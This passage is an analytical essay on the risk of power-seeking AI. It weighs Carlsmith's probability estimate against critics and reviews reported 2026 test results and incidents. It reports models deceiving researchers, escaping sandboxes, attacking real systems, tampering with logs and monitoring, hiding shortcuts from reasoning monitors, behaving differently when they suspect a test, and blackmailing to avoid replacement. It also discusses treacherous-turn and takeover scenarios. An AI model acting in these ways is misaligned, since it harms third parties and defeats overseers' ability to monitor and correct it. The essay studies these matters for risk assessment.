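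The penalty works for harms that the designers think of. Russell replied that Facebook had built its platform to maximise clicks, which was the wrong objective for a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw the same case as a success because the company changed the objective when the trouble became clear. Both descriptions fit, but Facebook could make the change because its software did nothing to prevent it, and Russell worries about systems that would prevent such a change. The guardian has a similar weakness, since its makers also have to give it the right goals. The coffee robot's goal ends at delivery, which is a safeguard for short tasks, and Carlsmith also thinks that systems with short-term goals would have less reason to seek power. However, companies want agents that can work on long projects.

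In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove more generally that the best plan avoids shutdown under most rewards. In a simplified version of their result, a system can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and each state carries a different reward. "Off" has the highest reward in only a tenth of the possible arrangements of these rewards. In the other nine tenths, the best plan is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that the best plans would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

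Thorstad replies that training does not assign rewards at random. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old woman crossing the road, even though there may be many more ways to harm her than to help her. He also considers a version of the example in which designers replace "off" with ninety harmless states in which the machine counts sheep for ever. The same reasoning then implies that about 91% of arrangements of rewards favour counting sheep. A clever system might treat the ninety states as one, but in that case the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the original example too.

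Thorstad's main objection is that a system will not necessarily pursue power just because power is useful, still less pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has found that a superintelligent agent might prefer to keep its options open, but he adds that disempowering people could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

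Carlsmith partly answers this by noting that most people do not try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. People often hold back because power is hard to gain, and it would be far easier to gain for a system much more capable than its overseers. But in Thorstad's bank robbery example, scruples prevent the robbery even though the robber would get away with it. The dispute therefore depends on whether training will give a system something that works like scruples and holds in new situations, which instrumental convergence cannot settle. If training does, the usefulness of power does little harm.

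### Why good behaviour may prove little

Suppose a system has learned the wrong goal and understands its situation. Measured by that goal, the outcome is worth 10 if the system keeps working as told, 100 if it escapes control, and 0 if it tries to escape and people catch and retrain it. An attempt with probability *q* of success is worth 100*q* on average, so trying to escape is the better choice only when *q* is above 10%. Below that, the system does best by behaving exactly as an aligned one would. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the established name "treacherous turn" for a system that looks aligned in training and reveals other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough.

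This would undermine the usual way of building trust in a machine, which is to watch it work for a while. Carlsmith points out that good behaviour could continue long after release. It might end only when something else, such as damage from other misaligned systems, weakened people's ability to respond. Training could even favour such a system. Many goals would give a strategically aware system a reason to score well, since a good score leads to release and more influence, but only a few of those goals match what the developers want.

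No amount of good behaviour can disprove the claim that an AI is hiding its goals. But the AI would have to care about results far enough ahead to wait for them, stand to gain from release, and fool people who are looking for deception. Carlsmith calls this a fairly specific pattern and does not know how common it will be. Developers can also look for evidence that good behaviour alone cannot provide, by searching for situations that expose a hidden goal or trying to read the goal from the system's internal workings.

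### Competition and AI that does AI research

A developer who suspected all this could hold a system back, but whether it would depends partly on who pays for a mistake. Suppose releasing a system early would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage worldwide. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the world would be better off if the company waited. But bankruptcy limits the company's loss to what it is worth, say $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 billion and release looks profitable.

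Safety work that takes time or makes a system less useful adds to the pressure. Researchers call this burden an "alignment tax". Carlsmith expects the least cautious developers to start using risky systems first, and others to follow for fear of falling behind. He also lists forces that work against this, including regulation, legal liability and public anger. People have held back before. Several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have not pursued human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. These precedents suggest that restraint is possible after a visible disaster or when there is a clear taboo, but they give less reason to expect it with a product that works well, makes a lot of money and has so far harmed nobody.

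Correction also needs time, and AI could reduce the time available by speeding up its own development. Better AI does better research, which produces still better AI, in a loop known as recursive self-improvement. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027 because AI was already speeding up research.

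How fast AI can speed up its own development depends on which parts of the work it cannot speed up. Suppose AI's capability, on some measure, takes 12 months to double. Without any acceleration, six doublings would take six years. If each doubling halves the time the next one needs, six would take just under two years (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 months), and any number of further doublings would fit into the next few weeks. But if 3 of the original 12 months are spent waiting for new chips and long experiments, which better AI does not shorten, six doublings would take about three years, and each later one would take at least three months. If each advance also makes the next problem twice as hard, the acceleration disappears.

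Even the slower of the two accelerating cases would be difficult for a government that needs several years to pass a law. Carlsmith adds that rapid progress turns a small lead in time into a large lead in ability, which would help whoever is ahead, including a misaligned system. But he does not treat recursive self-improvement as essential to the argument, because people might fail to correct even a slowly growing problem if they never solved the underlying one.

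Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the loop seriously but question the evidence for it. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended research, where researchers don't start with a well-defined problem. When they had leading AI agents produce whole research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected them. Producing a whole paper is a better test of independent research than a coding benchmark, but it is less informative about a laboratory in which people choose the questions and AI does most of the remaining work. Such a laboratory could also shorten the time available for correction.

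### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report estimates how likely advanced AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems it covers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. The report splits the question into six premises and, unusually, gives each one a probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true.

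| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
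| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

The 40% for the difficulty of building safe versions is consistent with Carlsmith's view that full alignment would be very hard, because a system has to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, and people have some control over those. The 65% for a trillion dollars of damage allows for the possibility that smaller accidents lead people to act in time. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, so the permanent defeat of humanity would be a much larger step. Carlsmith thought people were more likely than not to prevent it.

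The result depends heavily on the inputs. A reader in 2026 might consider the first two premises almost certain, now that companies compete to sell AI agents. Setting both to 100% and leaving Carlsmith's other figures unchanged raises the product to 9.9%. With his original figures for those two, raising both the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance of total disempowerment from 40% to 80% gives 20.6%. A sceptic who instead lowered difficulty and disempowerment to 10% each would get 0.3%.

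Carlsmith similarly tried low and high figures for the premises and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He said his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his original estimate of 5%, which is still widely known, to more than 10%.

### Whether the multiplication misleads

Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has criticised arguments of this form under the name "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely assign a probability as high as 98% to any claim about the future, however strong it is. If they divide a claim into ten steps and give each 90%, the product is 35%. With twenty steps it is 12%, so the same claim seems less likely only because it was divided into more steps.

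People also find it hard to estimate the probability of each step as if the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is a hard problem. If it is hard, there is an 80% chance that companies build dangerous systems and, once they have, an 80% chance that nobody can stop them. If it is easy, neither thing happens. Before learning which is true, a person would give each event 40%, and might multiply these to get 16%. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32%. Companies would build dangerous systems only if the problem was hard, so the second figure should have been 80%. Carlsmith defined his probabilities to avoid this mistake, but he knew that it is difficult to imagine the earlier steps having happened and adjust far enough.

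A catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Carlsmith's approach of listing what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and proposes asking instead what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that takes five achievements, such as a reliable method of alignment and its use by every leading developer, and each has a 90% chance given the others, the chance of getting there is only 59%. Falling short would not always mean catastrophe, so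 41% is too high as an estimate of the risk. Still, multiplying several 90% estimates lowers the chance of whichever outcome requires all the steps, which is reassuring if that outcome is catastrophe and alarming if it is safety.

Carlsmith tried to correct for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Multiplied together, these again give about 5%. He also rewrote the argument as a list of reasons why things would turn out well. But he adjusted the numbers to agree with one another, so their agreement is not independent support for the estimate.

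Estimating the risk in fewer steps can make it seem too high, because assumptions go unnoticed. A worried person might give "AI will take over" a 50% chance without considering that it requires developers to build systems that plan, the systems to have the wrong goals, companies to release them anyway, and every attempt to stop them to fail. That person may also assume without noticing, for example, that governments would ignore a trillion-dollar accident. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own work, because the story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried. His calculation is most useful for finding where two people disagree, and its final figure is much less reliable than the arithmetic makes it seem.

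### From near zero to near certainty

LeCun is among the least worried about this risk. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because of how they evolved, they wrote, and AI did not evolve. This is a good answer to films about resentful robots, but not to Russell's argument, in which the coffee robot disables the person without any such drive. LeCun's case against Russell therefore depends on the safeguards.

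LeCun has not become more worried since, as *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October. He blames recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the enclosures that should confine a program during a test, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). Later in October, he told an audience in Seoul that AI develops gradually across many fields, so an all-powerful system could not suddenly appear. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

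If progress is gradual, people will see smaller failures first and can learn from them, as aircraft engineers did from early crashes. Carlsmith accepts much of this, and expects people to contain some quite serious failures. But an AI system that had reason to behave well under observation might hide its faults from inspectors, which a cracked wing cannot do. Similarly, better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents in which agents got out through gaps, but would not explain why the agents did so.

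Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and complains that many of the young people who spread fear of AI have never built real products (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). That complaint hardly applies to Russell or Bengio, and it does not address the argument about learned goals. Carlsmith's version of the argument requires only a machine that beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, not one that is superior at everything.

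In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species that will act on the world by itself. They see it as a normal technology, a category that includes inventions as important as electricity and the internet. In their view, an invention changes society only as fast as people and organisations adopt it, which can take decades where safety is critical. If so, a hospital or power company would try AI on small jobs long before trusting it with large ones, and would have many chances to find faults.

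In a November 2026 statement, Kapoor and colleagues keep this emphasis while expecting AI to continue improving quickly. A drug discovered in a day would still need years of clinical trials, yet they observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics believe superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. They regard alignment as one defence among many and call for more work on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm from any source.

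Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine in a year, but a weaker reason to doubt that it might escape human control. A misaligned agent would not need a regulator's approval to break into a computer, and AI companies can use new systems in their own research long before hospitals buy them. Resilience would help to some extent against such an agent, but how much depends on whether superhuman skill at planning and hacking translates into power over the physical world. Kapoor and colleagues differ most from the pessimists on this question.

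At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superintelligence with methods like today's would almost certainly cause human extinction. In their view, developers grow these systems and do not understand the result. Training would leave a superintelligence with strange goals only loosely related to the intended ones, much as evolution left people with a taste for ice cream. Very few such goals would be best achieved by leaving room for humans. People would lose the resulting conflict, though nobody can say how, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a chess computer without predicting its moves.

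Like Bostrom in 2002, Yudkowsky and Soares do not think trial and error will help. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must work the first time on one that could. They therefore want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

The claim is conditional, so it doesn't predict when or whether anyone will build such a system, but holding it still requires great confidence. If someone has built one and each of Carlsmith's last four premises has a 95% chance, their combined probability is 81%. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject multiplying the premises this way, because they regard doom as the default and safety as requiring many things to go right. That view is correct only if training misses its target by a wide margin nearly every time, and Thorstad's objection applies fully here. The comparison with evolution gives only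 limited support, since evolution had no foresight and developers can inspect a system, test it and train it again.

The belief that people will have only one chance to keep AI under control is harder to dismiss. Some failures may appear only when a system is strong enough to overpower people, in which case earlier tests could not show whether a remedy works. Carlsmith's lower estimate depends on the hope that weaker systems will fail in similar ways, early and visibly enough for people to learn from them.

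## What tests and incidents show about current AI

Carlsmith hopes people can learn from early, visible failures of AI, and some of these have now happened. In 2026 AI agents attacked real computers during tests, tried to deceive researchers and worked around restrictions. Developers disclosed much of this themselves, and none of it amounted to a loss of control. These failures are good evidence about how training goes wrong, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do.

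### Whether training produces the intended goals

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to build a model that does as it is told, so this is fairly direct evidence that training can still fail to produce the behaviour a developer wants. But a model that oversteps its task is much less misaligned than one that would sacrifice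 human control for some other goal, which is the degree of misalignment Thorstad asks about.

Most of the examples in Carlsmith's report are of systems that exploit a faulty reward within one narrow task, like the boat in the race, but the effects can also spread to behaviour that has little to do with the task. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which a model trained on real coding environments from Claude's development learned to cheat on the coding tasks. It then also hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Anthropic's model was experimental, though, and developers who know about the effect can look for it.

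### Acting beyond the task

The closest behavior to power-seeking in current AI systems is an agent taking access that nobody gave it. Anthropic tests for this in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often a model uses login credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

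In July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic identified four incidents, all in tests that one outside partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Claude later reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found no other case as severe.

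It is unclear whether these incidents show misalignment. A model that attacks a real company because its instructions describe a simulation has its facts wrong, so under Google DeepMind's scheme the attack is arguably a mistake, not misalignment. A case from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to explain as a mistake. During a cybersecurity test, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access to match the tools of a human attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported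 that most came from Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic described more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During evaluations and the company's own work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, which Fortune covered in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable".

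Most of these actions look like shortcuts to finishing a job. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this for systems with short tasks, and it may also explain why OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Some laboratory cases fit this pattern less well. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript. It also counts attempts to protect another model or influence the result of an evaluation as failures of this kind. None of these actions resembles a plan to accumulate influence over months. Thorstad distinguishes finding power useful from pursuing it until people permanently lose control, and current systems still appear to do only the first.

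### What monitors can still see

Because a system could hide its aims, developers look for evidence of what lies behind its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. A second AI model can check this reasoning, or a record of the first model's actions, and raise an alarm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

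Google found by accident how training can spoil this evidence. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Training penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts, so it mentioned them less, which it could do without planning to deceive anyone. Google cites this run to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

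Models are also becoming harder to monitor for reasons other than such accidents. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write out its working, which gives a monitor something to read. The Chinese news site iFeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given topic out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

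AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and it refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused as often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

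This result is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1%. Anthropic measured how often the model goes out of bounds without being told to, while AISI told it to escape and measured how well it did. In these tests, propensity has fallen while ability has risen, and both are among the conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI's results follow a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions but harder to monitor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI also reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of its internal work. These attempts matter more than most of the incidents above because they were aimed at oversight. In those cases the agents' written reasoning remained transparent, and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found no evidence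 that agents had successfully tampered with it.

### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of the institute's pre-release test runs, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how a model behaves when it could misbehave. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

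The finding casts doubt on the other test results because their purpose is to predict behaviour outside tests. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a low failure rate may describe only how it acts under suspicion. Suppose the 96% also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, and let *a* be the rate of out-of-bounds behaviour when the model suspects a test and *b* the rate when it does not. The observed rate is then:

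$$0.96a + 0.04b = 0.031$$

If suspecting a test makes no difference to the model's behavior, it misbehaves 3.1% of the time either way. If it misbehaves 2% of the time when it suspects a test, it misbehaves about 30% of the time when it takes the situation for real. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, the rate when it takes the situation for real is about 78%. The test result alone cannot distinguish between these cases, because the model so rarely takes the situation for real.

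The high values of *b* are possible but not especially likely. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and may behave the same either way. A model that considers this possibility 96% of the time may also do so at work, where suspicion would restrain it too. Anthropic's figures also hint that high values are not especially likely. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which the company says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Yet Opus 5.5 had almost the same low rate in the sandbox. If suspicion explained most of the fall from 39%, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse, unless it had suspicions that it did not write down.

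There is also some evidence that models change their behaviour when observed. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when researchers told them a monitor was watching. But signs that a situation is a test do not always improve behaviour. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models' instructions described a simulation, which may have made the models less careful with systems that turned out to be real. A test could therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

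Evidence from ordinary use avoids part of this problem, because the tasks are real. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, reports that the company's monitoring caught the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. The monitoring found clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%, and no long-term strategic deception. These rates are low, but at ten million responses a day, the model could still circumvent restrictions up to a thousand times daily. The rates also include only the behavior that monitoring detected, and AISI's results suggest that monitoring will detect less as models improve.

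### Speed and competition

Carlsmith's argument also depends on how developers behave, and their record is mixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a new model, according to the company's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. These steps and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a leading company will sometimes give up time and revenue over misalignment before anything disastrous has happened.

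OpenAI's restraint was brief, however, and not all its rivals shared it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI released another model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Waiting a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than waiting years for a safe version, as Carlsmith's least cautious developer might have to.

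AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI accelerates research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. At a factor of 1.9, a year of research takes a little over six months. That is well short of a runaway loop in which each advance halves the time to the next. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although it called the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of these findings before METR signed off on it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low, but objects to its decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

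### Falling failure rates

The best evidence against the pessimists is that misbehaviour has become rarer as models have become more capable. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 played an agent in a simulated company and resorted to blackmail and other sabotage in up to 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or had conflicting goals, The Jerusalem Post reported. This figure is unrelated to AISI's 96%. Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival, and now says it has removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that diagnosis is right, the blackmail came from a training fault that developers could identify and fix, and it is weak evidence that capable systems develop a drive to survive.

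Results on other tests have improved too. The rate of destructive actions fell from 25% for Opus 4.5 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, another part of the summary of the Mythos Preview system card, also reports less cheating on computer tasks where models had been told not to cheat.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 25% (Opus 4.5) | 0.8% (Mythos Preview) |
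| Cheating on computer tasks | 31.6% (Opus 4.6) | 3.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| Use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | 39% (Mythos 5) | 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Undetected escapes when told to try | Less than 15% (earlier models) | 45% (Mythos 5.2) |

Progress has been uneven. Mythos 5 came out after Mythos Preview, yet it did badly in the sandbox test and took most of the unsanctioned actions AISI recorded. Failure rates also don't measure how much harm each failure does. The system card for Mythos Preview argued that rare failures have worse consequences in a more capable model (see *Overview*, from the same summary). The fall from 25% to 0.8% is a factor of about 31, so expected harm would have risen if each destructive action by the later model did more than 31 times as much damage.

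*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for optimism. AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic looked for ways to train small open models out of ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it does everything else, faster progress need not leave people with less opportunity to correct faults.

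The experiment covered failures that researchers had already identified and could measure. An agent can try hundreds of remedies for sycophancy because it can score each one. No comparable score exists for a hidden goal that a system acts on only after release. Google's accident also shows that a measured failure can decline while the unmeasured version grows, so automated researchers would need tests that a remedy cannot pass while making the unmeasured failure worse.

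### Why METR agreed that present risk is low

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty. METR examined the "low" rating, as it stood in July, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

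How long a low risk rating stays valid depends on the reason for it. If risk were low because developers had learned to give systems the right goals, that knowledge might carry over to stronger models. But a rating based on models' limited ability becomes less reliable each time they improve.

The most dangerous kind of misalignment is also hard to detect by testing weak systems. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal it would act on if it could succeed. A model too weak to succeed would behave well whether or not it had such a goal, so a perfect test record would leave the estimate at 10%. If the tests offered a chance of success so convincing that half of the models with such a goal would take it, a perfect record would lower the estimate to about 5%. Testers would have to make that chance look real to systems that already suspect that most situations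 are tests.

The recorded failures provide modest evidence, which good behaviour does not, that the systems of 2026 have no hidden long-term plans. A strategic deceiver would have avoided many of these failures, since they were clumsy, brought little lasting benefit and led developers to tighten controls. Some findings about the causes of failures should also apply to more capable systems, for example that penalising a model's written reasoning can make it conceal shortcuts. The failure rates are less likely to apply. A 3.1% rate in a sandbox describes one model in one set of situations, and a far more capable system would have options that no current test includes.

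## How severe the harm could be

The failures of 2026 did little damage because people noticed them and could step in. That might not be possible with a far more capable system. Unlike an asteroid, a misaligned AI could respond to each countermeasure, for instance by copying itself elsewhere before anyone shut down its data centre. Human enemies adapt too, but people have long practice at guessing what other people will do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice, in which case that practice would be of little use.

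They add that AIs that can copy themselves could eventually outnumber people. Copies also share faults, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures may no longer be isolated if essential institutions depend on the same models. Suppose ten countries each run their power grid with an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing disastrously each year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same model and a single fault causes the failures, the chance could be as high as 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a country that loses power alone can get help from its neighbours. However, a developer who still controls the model can repair a shared fault everywhere with one update.

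After an earthquake, undamaged regions send food, engineers and money. If a failure reached every country at once, no region would be left to send help. A misaligned superintelligence could combine planning with worldwide reach, and it might remain after the initial disaster and prevent people from recovering. Nuclear war and pandemics share some of these features, since generals adapt and viruses spread across borders, but a virus cannot plan and a war can end when one side surrenders.

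### A sudden seizure of power

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls an abrupt catastrophe of this sort "decisive". In a typical version, AI speeds up its own development until one system is far more capable than anything people could use against it. The system copies itself, gains money and computing power, and takes control of physical equipment or of people who will act for it. It then disables its opponents before they can organise. Rendall and colleagues note that the first state to build a superintelligence might hope to dominate all the others this way. But if the superintelligence escaped control, it could dominate every state, including the one that built it.

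People could survive such a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the philosopher Adam Bales's three forms of disempowerment. AI could rule people directly (domination), weaken their ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Someone who was only disenfranchised might live comfortably and notice little change from day to day.

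The likelihood that a takeover would succeed is hard to judge because people who warn of one rarely describe it in detail. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety, wrote in September 2026 that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Claims Journal's *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, dismisses the scenarios as "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit. The companies' motives don't affect whether the scenarios are possible, but without a specified path, nobody can check where human defences would hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore calls for separate evidence that the harm would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, and that people could not recover afterwards.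 A high score on a reasoning test is not evidence for any of these.

A superintelligence far more powerful than humanity would not necessarily cause a disaster. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers cases in which humanity's position gets weaker. At first, people can still punish a superintelligence. Then it is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what people produce, and after that it has no rivals. The worst case is a powerful system with no long-term stake in humanity's future. A system that expected to keep gaining from human work for years would have a selfish reason to keep people alive and productive. It would lose that reason if machines could do the same work more cheaply.

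### A gradual loss of influence

People could lose their influence even if no AI tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because institutions cannot work without them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If AI did most of the work, companies and states could prosper without most people, and would have less reason to look after them.

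Competition would push companies to hand decisions over to AI. A company that insisted on human approval of every decision would lose business to a faster competitor that let AI decide. Employers and students would also invest less in human skills as they came to expect work to be automated, which would make automation even more attractive.

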